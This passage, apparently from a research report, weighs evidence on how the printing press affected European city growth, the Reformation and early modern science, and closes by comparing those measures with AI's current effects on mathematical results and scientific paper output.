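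| Draws 3,000 villagers to A and 1,000 to B | 15,000 | 13,000 | 20 points | 4,000 |

A historian would see the same gap between A and B in each of the last three rows, equal in size to the one Dittmar found. In the third row, printing only moved growth from B to A, and the gap of 2,000 people is twice what A gained because it includes B's loss. In the last row, B gains as well, perhaps because its merchants learned from A's, so the gap understates printing's effect.

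Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century. These shares assume that presses did not slow growth in towns without one, and an online appendix offers evidence for this assumption. On simple averages, Spanish towns without a press shrank by 0.15 log points while those with one grew by 0.37. That could mean presses drew growth away from other towns, but war or disease could have produced the same pattern. In England, by contrast, both groups grew on average.

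This calculation generously assumes that all the growth was new, not drawn from other towns. The 135 press towns had about 3.2 million people in 1500 and perhaps 4.2 million in 1600. If a press made a town 21 per cent larger, printing accounted for about 700,000 of the people living there in 1600. The instrumental-variable estimate raises that to about 1.8 million. These figures are between 1 and 3 per cent of Western Europe's population of around 65 million. If each of these people produced 50 per cent more in town than in a village, this growth would have raised total output by between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent over the century.

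This sum leaves out any gain to people who already lived in the towns and any benefit after 1600. Even so, it explains how both sides could be right about the sixteenth century, since printing could have transformed some towns without visibly changing national output.

### What data would settle it

Registers of new citizens, apprentices and marriages often give a person's place of origin. They can help show whether newcomers to press towns came mainly from villages, which would add to the total urban population, or from towns without a press, which would only shift people between towns. Such records survive unevenly and tend to leave out the poor.

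A rougher test needs only existing population estimates. If presses drew people from nearby towns, towns without a press should have grown more slowly near a press town than far from one. If knowledge spilled over to neighbours, the nearby towns should have grown faster. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out, so it would help to check whether regions with more presses per head gained people overall, using population figures that include villages.

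Wages would show whether anyone was better off, but all the wage series that are long enough come from towns with a press. Even ten or twenty series from towns without one, starting before 1450, would make a comparison possible. In the meantime, someone could rerun Dittmar's regressions with clocks and monasteries included and with Conley and Kelly's corrections for neighbouring towns. If ports still had an advantage, it would be much harder to dismiss.

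## Religion: did printing spread the Reformation?

Printing's effect on religion is easier to study than its effect on city growth, because historians often know the year a city changed its religion, while population estimates come only once a century. In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor in the small Saxon town of Wittenberg, circulated 95 theses against abuses in the Catholic Church, including the sale of indulgences, which promised buyers a lighter punishment for their sins. Printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel soon issued editions. By 1520 Luther's thirty publications had sold more than 300,000 copies, and within four decades much of Germany had left the Catholic Church. Many people credit the press with this break, the Protestant Reformation, but Febvre and Martin, who rated the press highly in other respects, called the idea that it gave birth to the Reformation "ridiculous".

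### Cities with and without a press

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that European cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. According to his 2012 draft, he recorded whether each city was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He allowed for its size, whether it had a bishop or a university, whether it governed itself, and its distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. Like Dittmar, he used distance from Mainz as an instrument, so the same doubts apply.

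The result depends on the adjustments. In a simple comparison, cities with a press were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant. Rubin attributes this largely to city size. Geography probably contributed too, since more than half of the press towns in Dittmar's sample were in Italy, Spain and France, which stayed mostly Catholic.

In the 2012 draft, the estimated effect of a press was 52 percentage points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. The published figure appears to be the last and smallest. Rubin suggests that early printing helped the Reformation to take hold, while politics mattered more to where it lasted. The 1530 estimate of 52 points looks high. By that year about a third of German-speaking cities had become Protestant, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of the leading printing centres of the late fifteenth century, a gap of about 30 points even before allowing for the printing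 centres' size. Rubin's evidence on pamphlets is weaker. Of the German-speaking cities that printed a religious pamphlet before 1530, 43 per cent became Protestant, against 30 per cent of the rest. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six if pamphlets made no difference.

The result also rests mostly on the Holy Roman Empire, because religion in Rubin's data does not vary between cities within Spain, Italy, Portugal, England or Scandinavia. Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, compared publishing across Europe and found that regional print industries differed so much in structure that some helped controversial writing and others held it back. France departed from the German pattern "in almost every particular", and they question whether print and Protestantism had any natural affinity. England also fits poorly with the idea that printing spread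 Protestantism. Few of its cities had presses, yet it became Protestant after Henry VIII broke with Rome, largely for political reasons.

### Competing printers

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, argued that the number of printers in a city mattered more than whether it had a press. The figures below come from their 2017 draft, *New Media and Market Structure*.

About 40 per cent of printing cities had only one firm. City councils, which at first opposed the reformers, gave printers steady work, so a sole printer who published Luther could lose that work or see the council invite a rival. Where there were several printers, usually only one worked for the council, and the others had less to lose. Many printers would work for either side. In Strasbourg all five major firms, including one run by a committed Catholic, published Protestant works, and the Erfurt printer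 Johan Knappe published both Luther and the pope's condemnation of him. Competition also made books cheaper. In their summary for the LSE website, the two economists report that prices in a city fell by 25 per cent when another firm opened.

Dittmar and Seabold measured what printers published using a catalogue of 299,000 editions from 1454 to 1600. Because sixteenth-century titles were long and descriptive, the economists could use them to classify authors by religion. They identified the title phrases that Protestants and Catholics favoured, using 459 authors whose religion historians know, and then classified everyone else by these phrases. Protestant titles often announced a sermon, for example, while Catholic ones mentioned "the sacrament of the altar". The method classified known authors correctly 86 per cent of the time.

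They then compared 191 German-speaking cities by the number of printing firms active between 1508 and 1517, before Luther's theses were known. They used printers' deaths in that decade as an instrument, much as Dittmar had done for city growth, because cities that wanted reform might also have attracted more printers. The deaths made room for rivals and had no obvious connection with a city's religious views. The table shows how many more titles each kind of city printed between 1518 and 1554, with standard errors in brackets.

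| Comparison | Extra Protestant titles | Extra Catholic titles |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more firms instead of one | 265 (75) | 3 (17) |
| One additional firm | 35 (19) | 17 (11) |
| One additional firm, using printers' deaths | 134 (60) | 56 (28) |

The first row, which compares cities within the same area, is strong evidence that competition helped the Protestants in particular. Without that restriction, the estimate is similar but has a standard error of 199. The last row is weaker evidence because competition also raised Catholic output, and Dittmar and Seabold accept that they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on both sides. The instrument may also partly reflect how they counted firms. If a printer died in 1512 and a newcomer replaced him, the city would count as having two firms that decade even if it never had two at once. Competition fairly clearly produced more religious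 printing, but it is less certain that it favoured one religion.

Protestant printing was also associated with new laws. From 1521, reformers and city councils passed church ordinances, which changed worship, set up public schools and expanded other public services. Before 1517, cities that would later pass such laws printed much the same religious material as cities that never did, but a gap opened in the 1520s. Cities that printed one standard deviation more Protestant titles between 1518 and 1521 were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass a law by 1554. Dittmar and Seabold find an effect in the same direction when they use printers' deaths to estimate it. In an earlier version, *Media, markets and institutional change*, they found that competition between printers mattered most in cities with the least independence from feudal lords. This makes sense if print gave citizens a way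 around authorities they could not otherwise influence.

Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, found that cities with these laws later attracted and produced more highly educated people and grew faster. Once they took the laws into account, whether a city was Protestant made no further difference to its growth. Part of the growth that Dittmar attributed to merchants' manuals may therefore have come through schools and public services instead.

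Dittmar and Seabold also measured the link between merchants' manuals and city growth. They identified 1,151 editions of these manuals printed between 1474 and 1600. Once they accounted for manuals, the total number of books had almost no link to growth. When the death of a manual printer let in competitors, each additional manual was associated with 0.7 to 2.5 per cent more growth over the century. Printing cities averaged about five manuals, which would imply roughly 4 to 13 per cent more growth, compared with average growth of 30 per cent.

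They also counted the people from each city in the standard dictionary of German biography. When a printer of manuals died in the decade a generation turned 20, that generation later had 0.74 more notable people in careers outside the church and nobility, against an average of 0.40. This fits the idea that young adults learned from the new manuals. But some estimates for deaths at or before the generation's birth were even larger, though very uncertain, so the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears.

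### Preachers, princes and neighbours

Most Germans could not read, so printed ideas had to reach them through other people. Pamphlets were usually about eight pages long and easy to hide, and readers could recite them in public. They mainly reached clergy and educated townspeople, who passed the ideas on from the pulpit. Personal connections mattered too. In Nuremberg, powerful friends of Luther appointed sympathetic preachers. In Zürich, the city arrested a printer and his workers for breaking the Lenten fast, which Zwingli had witnessed. Zwingli defended them in a sermon, and the printed version started a public debate. It is hard to say how much of Zürich's reform to credit to the printer, the preacher or their friendship.

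Outside the self-governing cities, the ruler's decision often mattered more than any of these. *Adopting a New Religion* (2011) examines when rulers of German territories introduced the Reformation. Rulers near Wittenberg tended to do so earlier, and the evidence fitted an explanation based on political risk. The emperor might punish a ruler who converted, and the risk was smaller if a strong neighbour had already done so. On this account, rulers' willingness to convert mattered more than how quickly preachers or knowledge of the new faith reached them.

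The two explanations need not conflict. Fifty of the 65 imperial cities, which answered directly to the emperor, accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Their councils were more exposed to pamphlets and popular pressure than princes were. After the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, most rulers could choose the religion of their own lands, which would help explain why Rubin's estimate shrinks over the century.

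### Which measures moved

Church ordinances are probably the best single measure of religious change in this period. They are dated, they differ between neighbouring cities, and people at the time could have counted them. They also record a commitment to spend money and run schools, which is stronger evidence of change than a count of pamphlets.

The religious share of titles is a poor measure here because the important change was in what religious books argued. According to *Print and the Reformation*, half of all books printed between 1450 and 1520 were Bibles, sermons, service books or devotional works. Over the whole period from 1454 to 1600, religious works made up 35 per cent of the editions in Dittmar and Seabold's data. The two counts use different definitions, but neither suggests that the Reformation raised the share.

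The evidence on the language of books is clearer. In the decade before 1517, a third of works printed in the Empire were in a vernacular, mainly German, and most of the rest were in Latin. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, compared cities that became Protestant with those that stayed Catholic. Before 1517, religious printing in the vernacular followed similar trends in both groups. In the first decade afterwards, it rose by 50 per cent in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, while Latin printing showed no such difference. Non-religious printing in the vernacular also rose by 26 per cent relative to Catholic cities, averaged over three decades. Protestant cities gained many more German-language schools too, but only after about two decades.

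Catholic cities close to a Protestant one increased their religious vernacular printing more than Catholic cities further away. Comparing Protestant with Catholic cities therefore understates the Reformation's total effect, because part of it spread to the Catholic cities. Looking at vernacular printing at only one date could also mislead, because Latin works outnumbered vernacular ones again by the end of the sixteenth century, and the lasting shift came only in the mid-1600s.

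Another measure is how hard the authorities tried to stop a technology's effects. In *Freedom of the Press*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) collected data on all the books that the Catholic Church censored. Its indexes of forbidden books covered Protestants and any other authors whose ideas conflicted with Catholic doctrine. In a later summary, Becker and colleagues (2022) judged that the Church largely suppressed dissent but lost creative minds in doing so.

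Censorship was visible at the time, and it shows which effects powerful people feared. But it came late as a warning, since Rome issued its first general index in 1559, more than a century after Gutenberg. Before Luther, the Church had been one of the printers' best customers, ordering indulgences, service books and propaganda for war against the Turks. Censorship also measures fear better than influence, and an effective ban reduces the printing that historians want to count.

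Some of the largest changes barely affected total output. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) describes a massive shift of resources from religious to secular uses after the Reformation. If a ruler hired masons to build a palace instead of a monastery, and paid them the same, output would not change.

### Harms that economic measures leave out

Courts in Central Europe prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between the late 1400s and the 1700s and executed almost half of them, according to The India Forum (2025). Belief in witches was centuries old, but large-scale hunting began fairly suddenly. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) attribute it to the spread of a new idea that came with instructions for acting on it. The best-known source of those instructions was the *Malleus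 Maleficarum*, a manual for finding and trying witches, first printed in the 1480s. According to The India Forum's summary of the results, trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 rose sharply whenever new editions of the *Malleus* or similar manuals appeared.

This link is plausible but unproven. Printers brought out new editions when they expected buyers, and a wave of trials would have created buyers. A study that used printers' deaths, as Dittmar and Seabold did for pamphlets, could help show whether the editions led to the trials or the other way round.

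Whatever the cause, no economic measure would have registered the harm. About 45,000 people were executed over nearly three centuries, or about 150 a year, far too few to affect income per head. Consumer surplus would even count the manuals as a benefit, because it measures their value to the judges who bought them and leaves out the harm to the accused.

Religious war is a larger case of the same problem. In the Low Countries the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and Protestant princes fought the emperor in the Schmalkaldic War of 1546 and 1547. War reduces total output, but output per head may hold steady or even rise if enough people die, as it rose after the plague. Even if output fell, the statistics would not show whether printing had helped cause the war.

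### Religious books and habits of work

Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022), in *Technology of Cultural Transmission I*, argue that printing spread useful knowledge and religious ideas as parts of one process, though this report has so far treated them separately. They start by asking why religion was the most common subject of early printed books. Craftsmen learned most of their skills by practice, so there was little technical knowledge to print at first. The paper suggests that religious books taught rules that the growing market economy rewarded, such as hard work, saving, self-control and honesty with partners and employers. Unlike information, which helps people get what they already want, these rules changed what people wanted. In the paper's model, religious books dominate until enough technical knowledge has built up to fill the market.

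Their evidence is mostly about how people read. Households had few books and studied them closely, sometimes for a year at a time. Puritans, the stricter English Protestants, read the Bible aloud to children and servants, and conduct manuals set out the duties of husbands, wives, masters and apprentices. Demand was strong enough that England had 64,000 illegal copies of William Tyndale's English New Testament in 1530. The argument also suggests a reason for the long delay before English productivity rose. If Humphries and Weisdorf are right that the English worked more days from the seventeenth century, moral teaching could be one cause, though it would raise output through longer work rather than better technique.

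The simplest alternative is that people bought religious books because they enjoyed them or found them comforting. Ogilvie, Edwards and Küpker (2022), in *Economically Relevant Human Capital or Multi-Purpose Consumption Good*, studied individual records of book ownership in Württemberg, in south-western Germany, from 1610 to 1900. Many people owned books from an early date, and these were overwhelmingly religious. But the pattern of ownership did not fit the idea that books reflected economically useful skills. Württemberg is a good test because it was Protestant and its people had the books that, according to the theory, should have changed them.

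Other results count against the theory. Queiró found no reliable link between religious books and city growth, and Dittmar and Meisenzahl found none between Protestantism and growth once they allowed for the new laws. Hugh-Jones and Tvede could still be right, since new habits could have spread beyond the towns that printed the books, and the effect might have taken generations. A direct test would compare how much people saved, how many days they worked and how often they broke contracts in places with many conduct manuals and places with few. Until someone does this, the theory is an interesting explanation for what people read, but there is little evidence that reading it made them richer.

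### Sixty quiet years

More than sixty years passed between Gutenberg's first press and Luther's theses. Printers spread across Europe and books became much cheaper, but the Church's position still looked secure. An observer in 1510 might reasonably have concluded that printing strengthened the Church. Many early printers had produced too many copies of the same few texts and run out of money, and the survivors relied on the Church and governments for work. Religion changed very quickly after 1517. Protestant titles multiplied in 1518, cities began to pass Reformation laws in 1521, and by the 1540s the share of cities with such laws had stopped growing.

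A steady trend in religious measures before 1517 would therefore have been a bad guide to what came next. The number of competing printers, which was visible at the time, would have been a better one. It predicted where Protestant printing would later be heaviest, though not when the break with the Church would come or what it would be about. Cheap copying had made it possible to spread dissent on a large scale, but nobody did so until Luther.

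This pattern leaves the cause uncertain. The timing fits the view that printing made a Reformation possible, but there was only one Reformation, and it coincided with other events. The Ottoman advance in Europe, for example, pushed the pope and Emperor Charles V to make concessions to the reformers. A century before Luther, followers of the Czech preacher Jan Hus had established their own church in Bohemia without printing presses. Printing was therefore not necessary for a successful revolt against Rome, though it may have been necessary for one that spread as far as the Reformation.

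Comparisons between cities avoid some of these problems, because the Ottomans threatened cities regardless of how many printers they had. These comparisons give fairly good evidence that competition among printers affected how much religious material a city produced, and weaker evidence that it made cities more likely to become Protestant. They cannot show what would have happened if no city had had a press, because pamphlets and preachers travelled from cities with presses to other cities.

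## Science: did printing change who did science and how?

Many cities passed laws adopting the Reformation, but no such laws date the arrival of science, and historians disagree about when the Scientific Revolution began. Some start it in 1543, when Copernicus's astronomy and Vesalius's anatomy both appeared in print, others with Galileo's telescope around 1610, and others trace it back to the universities of the 1200s. In *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar avoids this dispute by estimating what employers paid for scientific knowledge and how many people taught and used it. The paper seems never to have gone beyond a preliminary 2019 draft, so its estimates deserve more caution than those of a finished study.

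### What professors earned

Italian universities are the best place to study scholars' pay, because by the 1400s Italian governments paid their professors in money and kept the payrolls. Elsewhere, as *Are scholars' wages correlated with their human capital* points out, scholars also lived on students' fees, church incomes and payments in kind, so a salary could be a small part of their income. Italian governments forbade professors to take other income from teaching.

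Dittmar collected 8,357 yearly salary records for 1400 to 1599 from Bologna, Florence, Padua, Pavia, Perugia, Pisa and Rome. The table uses 7,015 of them and gives pay as a multiple of a skilled building worker's yearly wage.

| Period | Median professor | Average professor | Professor at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1424 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 3.52 |
| 1450–1474 | 0.94 | 1.93 | 4.95 |
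| 1475–1499 | 1.36 | 2.87 | 7.38 |
| 1525–1549 | 2.07 | 3.66 | 8.08 |
| 1575–1599 | 2.29 | 3.42 | 7.79 |

The median professor earned about as much as a skilled craftsman before printing and twice as much afterwards. Economists missed this because they studied wages in the building trades, where the gap between skilled and unskilled workers hardly changed for centuries.

These ratios could also have risen because craftsmen became poorer. Italy's population grew by about half between 1450 and 1550, and if crowding lowered wages there as much as Bouscasse and colleagues found in England, craftsmen's real wages fell by about a quarter. A professor whose pay kept up with prices would then have gained about 35 per cent on a craftsman, but the median professor gained 120 per cent. Bank clerks, who could read and calculate but had not usually been to university, earned about as much as craftsmen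 throughout, so falling craft wages can't be the main explanation.

The mix of universities is a bigger worry. Pavia supplies about two fifths of the records, and those from Florence stop in 1463, so some of the rise in the median may reflect which payrolls survive.

### Comparing subjects instead of cities

Economists have used distance from Mainz as an instrument for early printing when studying its effects on city growth and religion. The same method cannot work for universities. Dittmar argues that university cities would have got a press in the 1400s wherever they were, so distance does not predict whether they had one.

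Dittmar relies instead on timing and on comparisons between subjects. "Science" here means medicine, surgery, anatomy, botany, astronomy, mathematics and natural philosophy (the study of nature before experiments became usual). The other group includes law, theology, rhetoric, poetry and classical languages. The calculation is

effect on science = (log pay in science − log pay elsewhere) after printing − the same gap before printing,

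with both groups working at the same university in the same quarter-century. Anything that raised everyone's pay at Pavia, such as a generous duke, cancels out.

Before printing, the gap between science professors and their colleagues showed no significant trend. In 1475–1499 it was 0.27 log points wider than in the previous quarter-century (standard error 0.12), so science professors had gained about 31 per cent on their colleagues. This gain stayed between 0.20 and 0.28 log points throughout the sixteenth century, though the estimate for 1525–1549 is very uncertain.

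But the comparison cannot rule out another cause that favoured science in particular, and the arts faculties give some reason to suspect one. There, pay in mathematics, astronomy and natural philosophy stayed close to pay in rhetoric and poetry until the early 1500s, so the gain before 1500 must have come mainly from medicine. The subjects that most people now associate with the Scientific Revolution gained about thirty years after Italy's first presses. By then, Europeans had also reached the Americas and French armies had invaded Italy.

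### Why a university would pay for fame

Scientific authors made little money from their books, because printers in other cities copied them freely. But they could gain a reputation, and universities already competed for famous scholars. The Venetian senate warned in 1413 that students followed famous teachers and that the university at Padua would suffer without such teachers. Printing let a scholar become famous among people who had never heard him lecture, and gave him a dated claim to have made a discovery first. In 1610 Galileo told a Medici official that he had hurried his telescope observations into print in case somebody else had made the same discoveries. He later left Padua to become court mathematician in Florence.

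Dittmar tested this by following individual professors. When an Italian professor published another work on science or mathematics, his pay rose by 0.67 log points, which nearly doubled it. At Heidelberg, Basel and Ingolstadt, it rose by 0.22 log points, or about 25 per cent. The Italian estimates for books on law and medicine were too uncertain to interpret, which is a problem for the publishing explanation because medicine gained first. Most professors never published anything, yet their pay also rose. Publishing may have helped a few scholars a great deal, but the general rise in pay needs a broader explanation, such as stronger demand for what professors knew.

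The evidence on teaching fits stronger demand for science teaching. In records of 29,016 lecture courses, the share on scientific subjects was falling slowly before printing and rose sharply from the late 1400s. If universities had paid more for science because few people could teach it, that share would probably have fallen. Student numbers grew no faster than Italy's towns, so universities were not simply coping with a rush of new students.

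### Graduates who took up science

No systematic lists of Italian graduates survive, so Dittmar used German lists covering 21,586 people who took degrees at 17 universities by 1550. The probability that a graduate became a doctor, mathematician or astronomer began to rise after printing arrived but before Luther's Reformation began in 1517, and the Reformation did not speed up the rise. Universities that later became Protestant had moved further towards science before then, perhaps because they were already more open to new ideas.

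The estimated share in scientific careers stays between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent, so the pattern depends on at most about 260 people. The lists give careers for only a third of graduates and do not show which professors taught science. Printed books could also have made doctors easier for later historians to find, which would raise the count even if no more graduates had become doctors.

### Humanism, universities, rulers and voyages

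Humanism, the movement to recover and teach classical literature, was changing Italian universities before printing. It might explain part of the general rise in pay, but it does not explain the turn to science. Before printing, pay was growing faster for professors of rhetoric, grammar, poetry and classical languages than for other professors, and afterwards the trend reversed. Many humanists had been hostile to medical and scientific research. Printers may have contributed to the reversal by accident. They produced so many humanist books that the Italian market collapsed in 1472, and this gave them a reason to try other subjects.

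Universities and rivalry between rulers had both existed for centuries, so on their own they are poor explanations for a change that began around 1470. They may have determined where printing had an effect. Dittmar followed 2,202 European cities from 1300 to 1649, using an 1863 German handbook of scientists. After 1450, the effect of a university on the chance that a city had an active scientist rose by 18 percentage points, and the effect of a royal court rose by 15. Cities in politically divided regions gained too. Before printing, cities with any of these advantages were no more likely than others to have a scientist. This agrees with the conditional version of Eisenstein's argument, in which printing needed competition to change institutions. However, a compiler in 1863 could find scientists more easily if they had left printed books, so the rise after 1450 could reflect better records.

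War and ocean voyages fit the later part of the timeline better. The economist Paul David suggested that Italian rulers wanted mathematicians for artillery and fortifications, and navigators needed astronomy. Both causes could have raised pay in mathematics and astronomy after 1500. Neither explains why medicine gained earlier or why German graduates were already changing careers. Printing also spread news of the voyages, so it may have been one way they influenced science.

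### Counting famous people

Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2019), in *How the medium shapes the message*, measured science by the birthplaces of people with biographies in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia. The number of such people born per head of world population was roughly constant for about 1,500 years, then rose by more than half around the time of Gutenberg. The rate for political and religious leaders showed no such break.

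The study could use distance from Mainz because it covered 5,335 places, most of which had neither a university nor a press. Getting a press before 1500 raised the logarithm of the number of famous scientists born in a place by 0.22, and that of famous artists by 0.30. The estimate for political leaders, 0.13, was not statistically significant, but its standard error was 0.08, so the data can't rule out that printing raised all three by the same amount. In a second test, each year's delay in getting a press delayed a city's first famous scientist by about 13 years, which is too large to believe as an effect of printing alone. The doubts about using distance from Mainz to study city growth apply here too.

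Jara-Figueroa and colleagues conclude that new media bias the historical record towards the kinds of people those media suit best. This modest claim is probably the right one for their data. Birthplaces also don't show where scientists worked. Copernicus, for example, was born in Toruń but studied in Italy.

### An index of academic human capital

Curtis, de la Croix and colleagues (2026), in *Academic human capital in European countries and regions, 1200–1793*, built a yearly index from 88,000 scholars at 375 universities and academies. They scored each scholar on 11 indicators, such as the length of the person's Wikipedia article and the number of titles and publishers in library catalogues. They compressed the indicators before combining them so that a few famous scholars would not dominate the index. Voltaire has about seven times as many recorded titles as the philosopher Charles Batteux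 (396 against 54), but after the compression, which works much like a logarithm, his score on that indicator is only about 1.4 times as high. The index for a region is the sum of its scholars' scores divided by its urban population.

On the index, northern Europe began to pull away from the south around 1500, a century before English productivity started to grow. That divergence fits the idea that scholarship led to growth. England, where growth went furthest, fits this idea badly, because its index peaked in the seventeenth century and stagnated after 1660, just as income per head was starting its long rise.

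The index also measures something broader than science. Luther ranks first, Newton 26th and Galileo 29th. The median scholar who worked only at a university scores zero. Library coverage ranges from 82 per cent of scholars in Protestant Germany to 17 per cent in Castile. Since the index rises with surviving publications, printing would raise it even if scholars knew no more than before.

### Personal ties and the language of novelty

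Ideas also spread through people who worked together. *Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio* (De la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello, 2025) links any two of 75,001 scholars who spent at least a year at the same institution in a similar field. It then simulates ideas spreading like infections, with some probability of passing from one colleague to another. In one simulation, the careful observation of plants spreads from the German botanist Leonhart Fuchs. Cities more exposed to it were more likely to set up a botanic garden. Cities more exposed to the mathematical astronomy of Johannes Regiomontanus were more likely to build an observatory.

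Both results control for distance from where the idea began, but large, rich universities would have had more visitors and more money for gardens anyway. The model also leaves out students and reading, so it cannot show how much scholars learned from colleagues rather than from books. In the simulations, removing the academies slowed the spread of every idea, but removing all the institutions of either England or France did not stop it. De la Croix and colleagues take this as a sign that no single region was essential.

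The language of scientific books also offers evidence of change. Dittmar found that their titles increasingly advertised something new. Over the same period, the share of scientific books in everyday languages instead of Latin rose from 1 to 60 per cent. Almelhem, Iyigun, Kennedy and Rubin (2023) score texts, not just titles, for belief in progress. Such scores are attractive because they draw on what people wrote at the time. But printers used novelty to sell books, so a rise may reflect advertising more than belief. By the late 1500s, science still made up only about 3 per cent of printed titles, so a change in its language may be weak evidence of what most readers thought.

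### From science to richer cities

The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives the best-known account of how such changes could eventually affect output. He calls the relevant part of science "useful knowledge", meaning tested findings that people can turn into practical inventions. On this account, a small number of highly skilled people mattered most, and what they could achieve depended on how easily they could find out what others already knew. Printing made this easier. But someone still had to test the claims in books and apply them to farming, machines or medicine, and universities that taught from ancient authorities in Latin were slow to do so.

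From about 1650, scholars founded academies to do this work. Members met to discuss experiments and local problems, and wrote to corresponding members elsewhere. Universities saw some academies as rivals. The scientific society at Haarlem, founded in 1752, won official approval only in 1761, after Leiden University had accepted that the society would not give lectures and would publish in Dutch.

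Zanardello (2025), in *Early Modern Academies, Universities and Growth*, compared the population of cities with and without academies up to 1900. A simple comparison would be misleading because academies opened in different decades. A city that got its academy in 1700 might still be growing because of it in 1750, which would make it a poor comparison for a city just founding one. Newer statistical methods use only cities not yet affected by an academy as the comparison group.

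Zanardello found that cities where most academy members worked on science grew about 15 per cent faster after a century than cities without scientific academies. Cities with literary academies grew 4 to 10 per cent more slowly for the first fifty years, but the gap then faded. Universities in cities with scientific academies improved by 40 per cent on a quality index after fifty years, and neighbouring cities grew faster.

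Comparing scientific with literary academies helps separate the effect of science from that of wealth, because a rich city could found either kind. But cities with more manufacturing may have preferred scientific ones. The gain from an academy founded in 1750 would appear around 1850, when coal and railways were also changing cities. Zanardello does not claim that the timing of foundations was random, but most founders were eminent scholars who wanted to revive science, which makes it less likely that they were responding to a boom.

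Dittmar and Meisenzahl found a similar pattern in Germany, in *The Research University, Invention, and Industry* (2022). In the 1700s, invention and manufacturing developed similarly in cities near universities and far from them. They shifted towards university cities only after political shocks pushed German universities towards science around 1800. Some of these cities had had universities for centuries by then, so what a university taught and studied seems to have mattered more than its presence.

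### Which measures moved first

| Measure | When it moved | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Price of books | From the 1460s | Anyone who bought them |
| Pay of medical professors | 1475–1499 | University paymasters |
| Science share of courses | Late 1400s | Anyone who compared old and new teaching lists |
| Careers of German graduates | Before 1517 | Hardly anyone, because so few were involved |
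| Pay in mathematics and astronomy | After 1500 | University paymasters |
| North–south gap in academic human capital | From 1500 | Nobody, since the index relies on modern sources |
| English productivity | Around 1600 | Nobody, since no one kept the statistics |
| Founding of scientific academies | From 1650 | Any educated person |
| Growth of cities with scientific academies | About a century after founding | Residents, but not its cause |

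Pay was the earliest sign of a change in science itself, and the payrolls that recorded it already existed. A clerk in Pavia around 1500 could have compared the salaries of medical and law professors with those of thirty years earlier. But the clerk might have misread the comparison, because pay had also changed in humanism, which had no known effect on output. Salaries reflect what employers want at the time, and they may want it for prestige.

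Anyone judging by the payrolls would also have picked Italy over England, where productivity grew first. Academic human capital in northern Italy was falling by 1600. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, examine one possible reason, Church censorship, which made forbidden ideas harder to find and discouraged scholars from developing them.

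## AI and the production of knowledge: which measures are moving

After Gutenberg, book prices fell first, then universities changed what they taught and paid for, and English productivity rose last. Researchers can already track rough equivalents for AI: the price of an answer, how much scholars and programmers produce, which subjects they choose, how their careers change and which open questions they settle.

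Some of these measures count products, which are things researchers make, such as papers and software. Others count results, which are new knowledge or abilities, such as a proof of an open conjecture. The fifteen early editions of Hermes Trismegistus were fifteen products, and they helped spread a mistake about the age of the text. Kepler's Rudolphine Tables were one product, but they made astronomers' predictions far more accurate. AI makes products and results even easier to confuse, because a language model can write a paper in minutes whether or not the paper contains a result.

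### What an answer costs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures raises the cost per result about elevenfold, to $1,100 to $11,000.

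A controlled test gives a similar figure. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open on a website devoted to them. They gave each of five AI models $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. Spending GPT-6 Astra's full budget on all 68 would cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. That cost per solution is near the top of the range for OpenAI's release, which makes sense because Bloom picked the problems partly for their difficulty.

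AI has also made existing answers easier to find. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the website that tracks them between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. According to Scientific American, AI tools then helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a model found an original proof with little human input. Finding a forgotten proof is valuable because the proof is of little use until someone does, but a count of status changes on the website does not distinguish rediscoveries from new proofs.

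### Papers and polished prose

Language models have increased the number of papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before journals accept them. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and noted how its word choices differed from the originals. They then looked for the same differences in later abstracts and counted an author as a language model user from the first paper that showed them.

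Authors who adopted AI models posted more papers than similar authors who did not: 36 per cent more in an archive for mathematics, physics and computing, 53 per cent more in one for biology and 60 per cent more in one for the social sciences. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 per cent, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that the models save the most time for people who write in a second language.

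The size of the effect is less certain, because the study can only date an author's adoption to a month when they posted a paper. Adoption dates therefore tend to fall in productive periods, and some of the apparent gain may have happened without AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Authors who heavily edited the model's text probably ended up in the comparison group, which would make the estimates too low. The data also stop in June 2024, before models could reason at length, so the estimates are probably too low for 2026.

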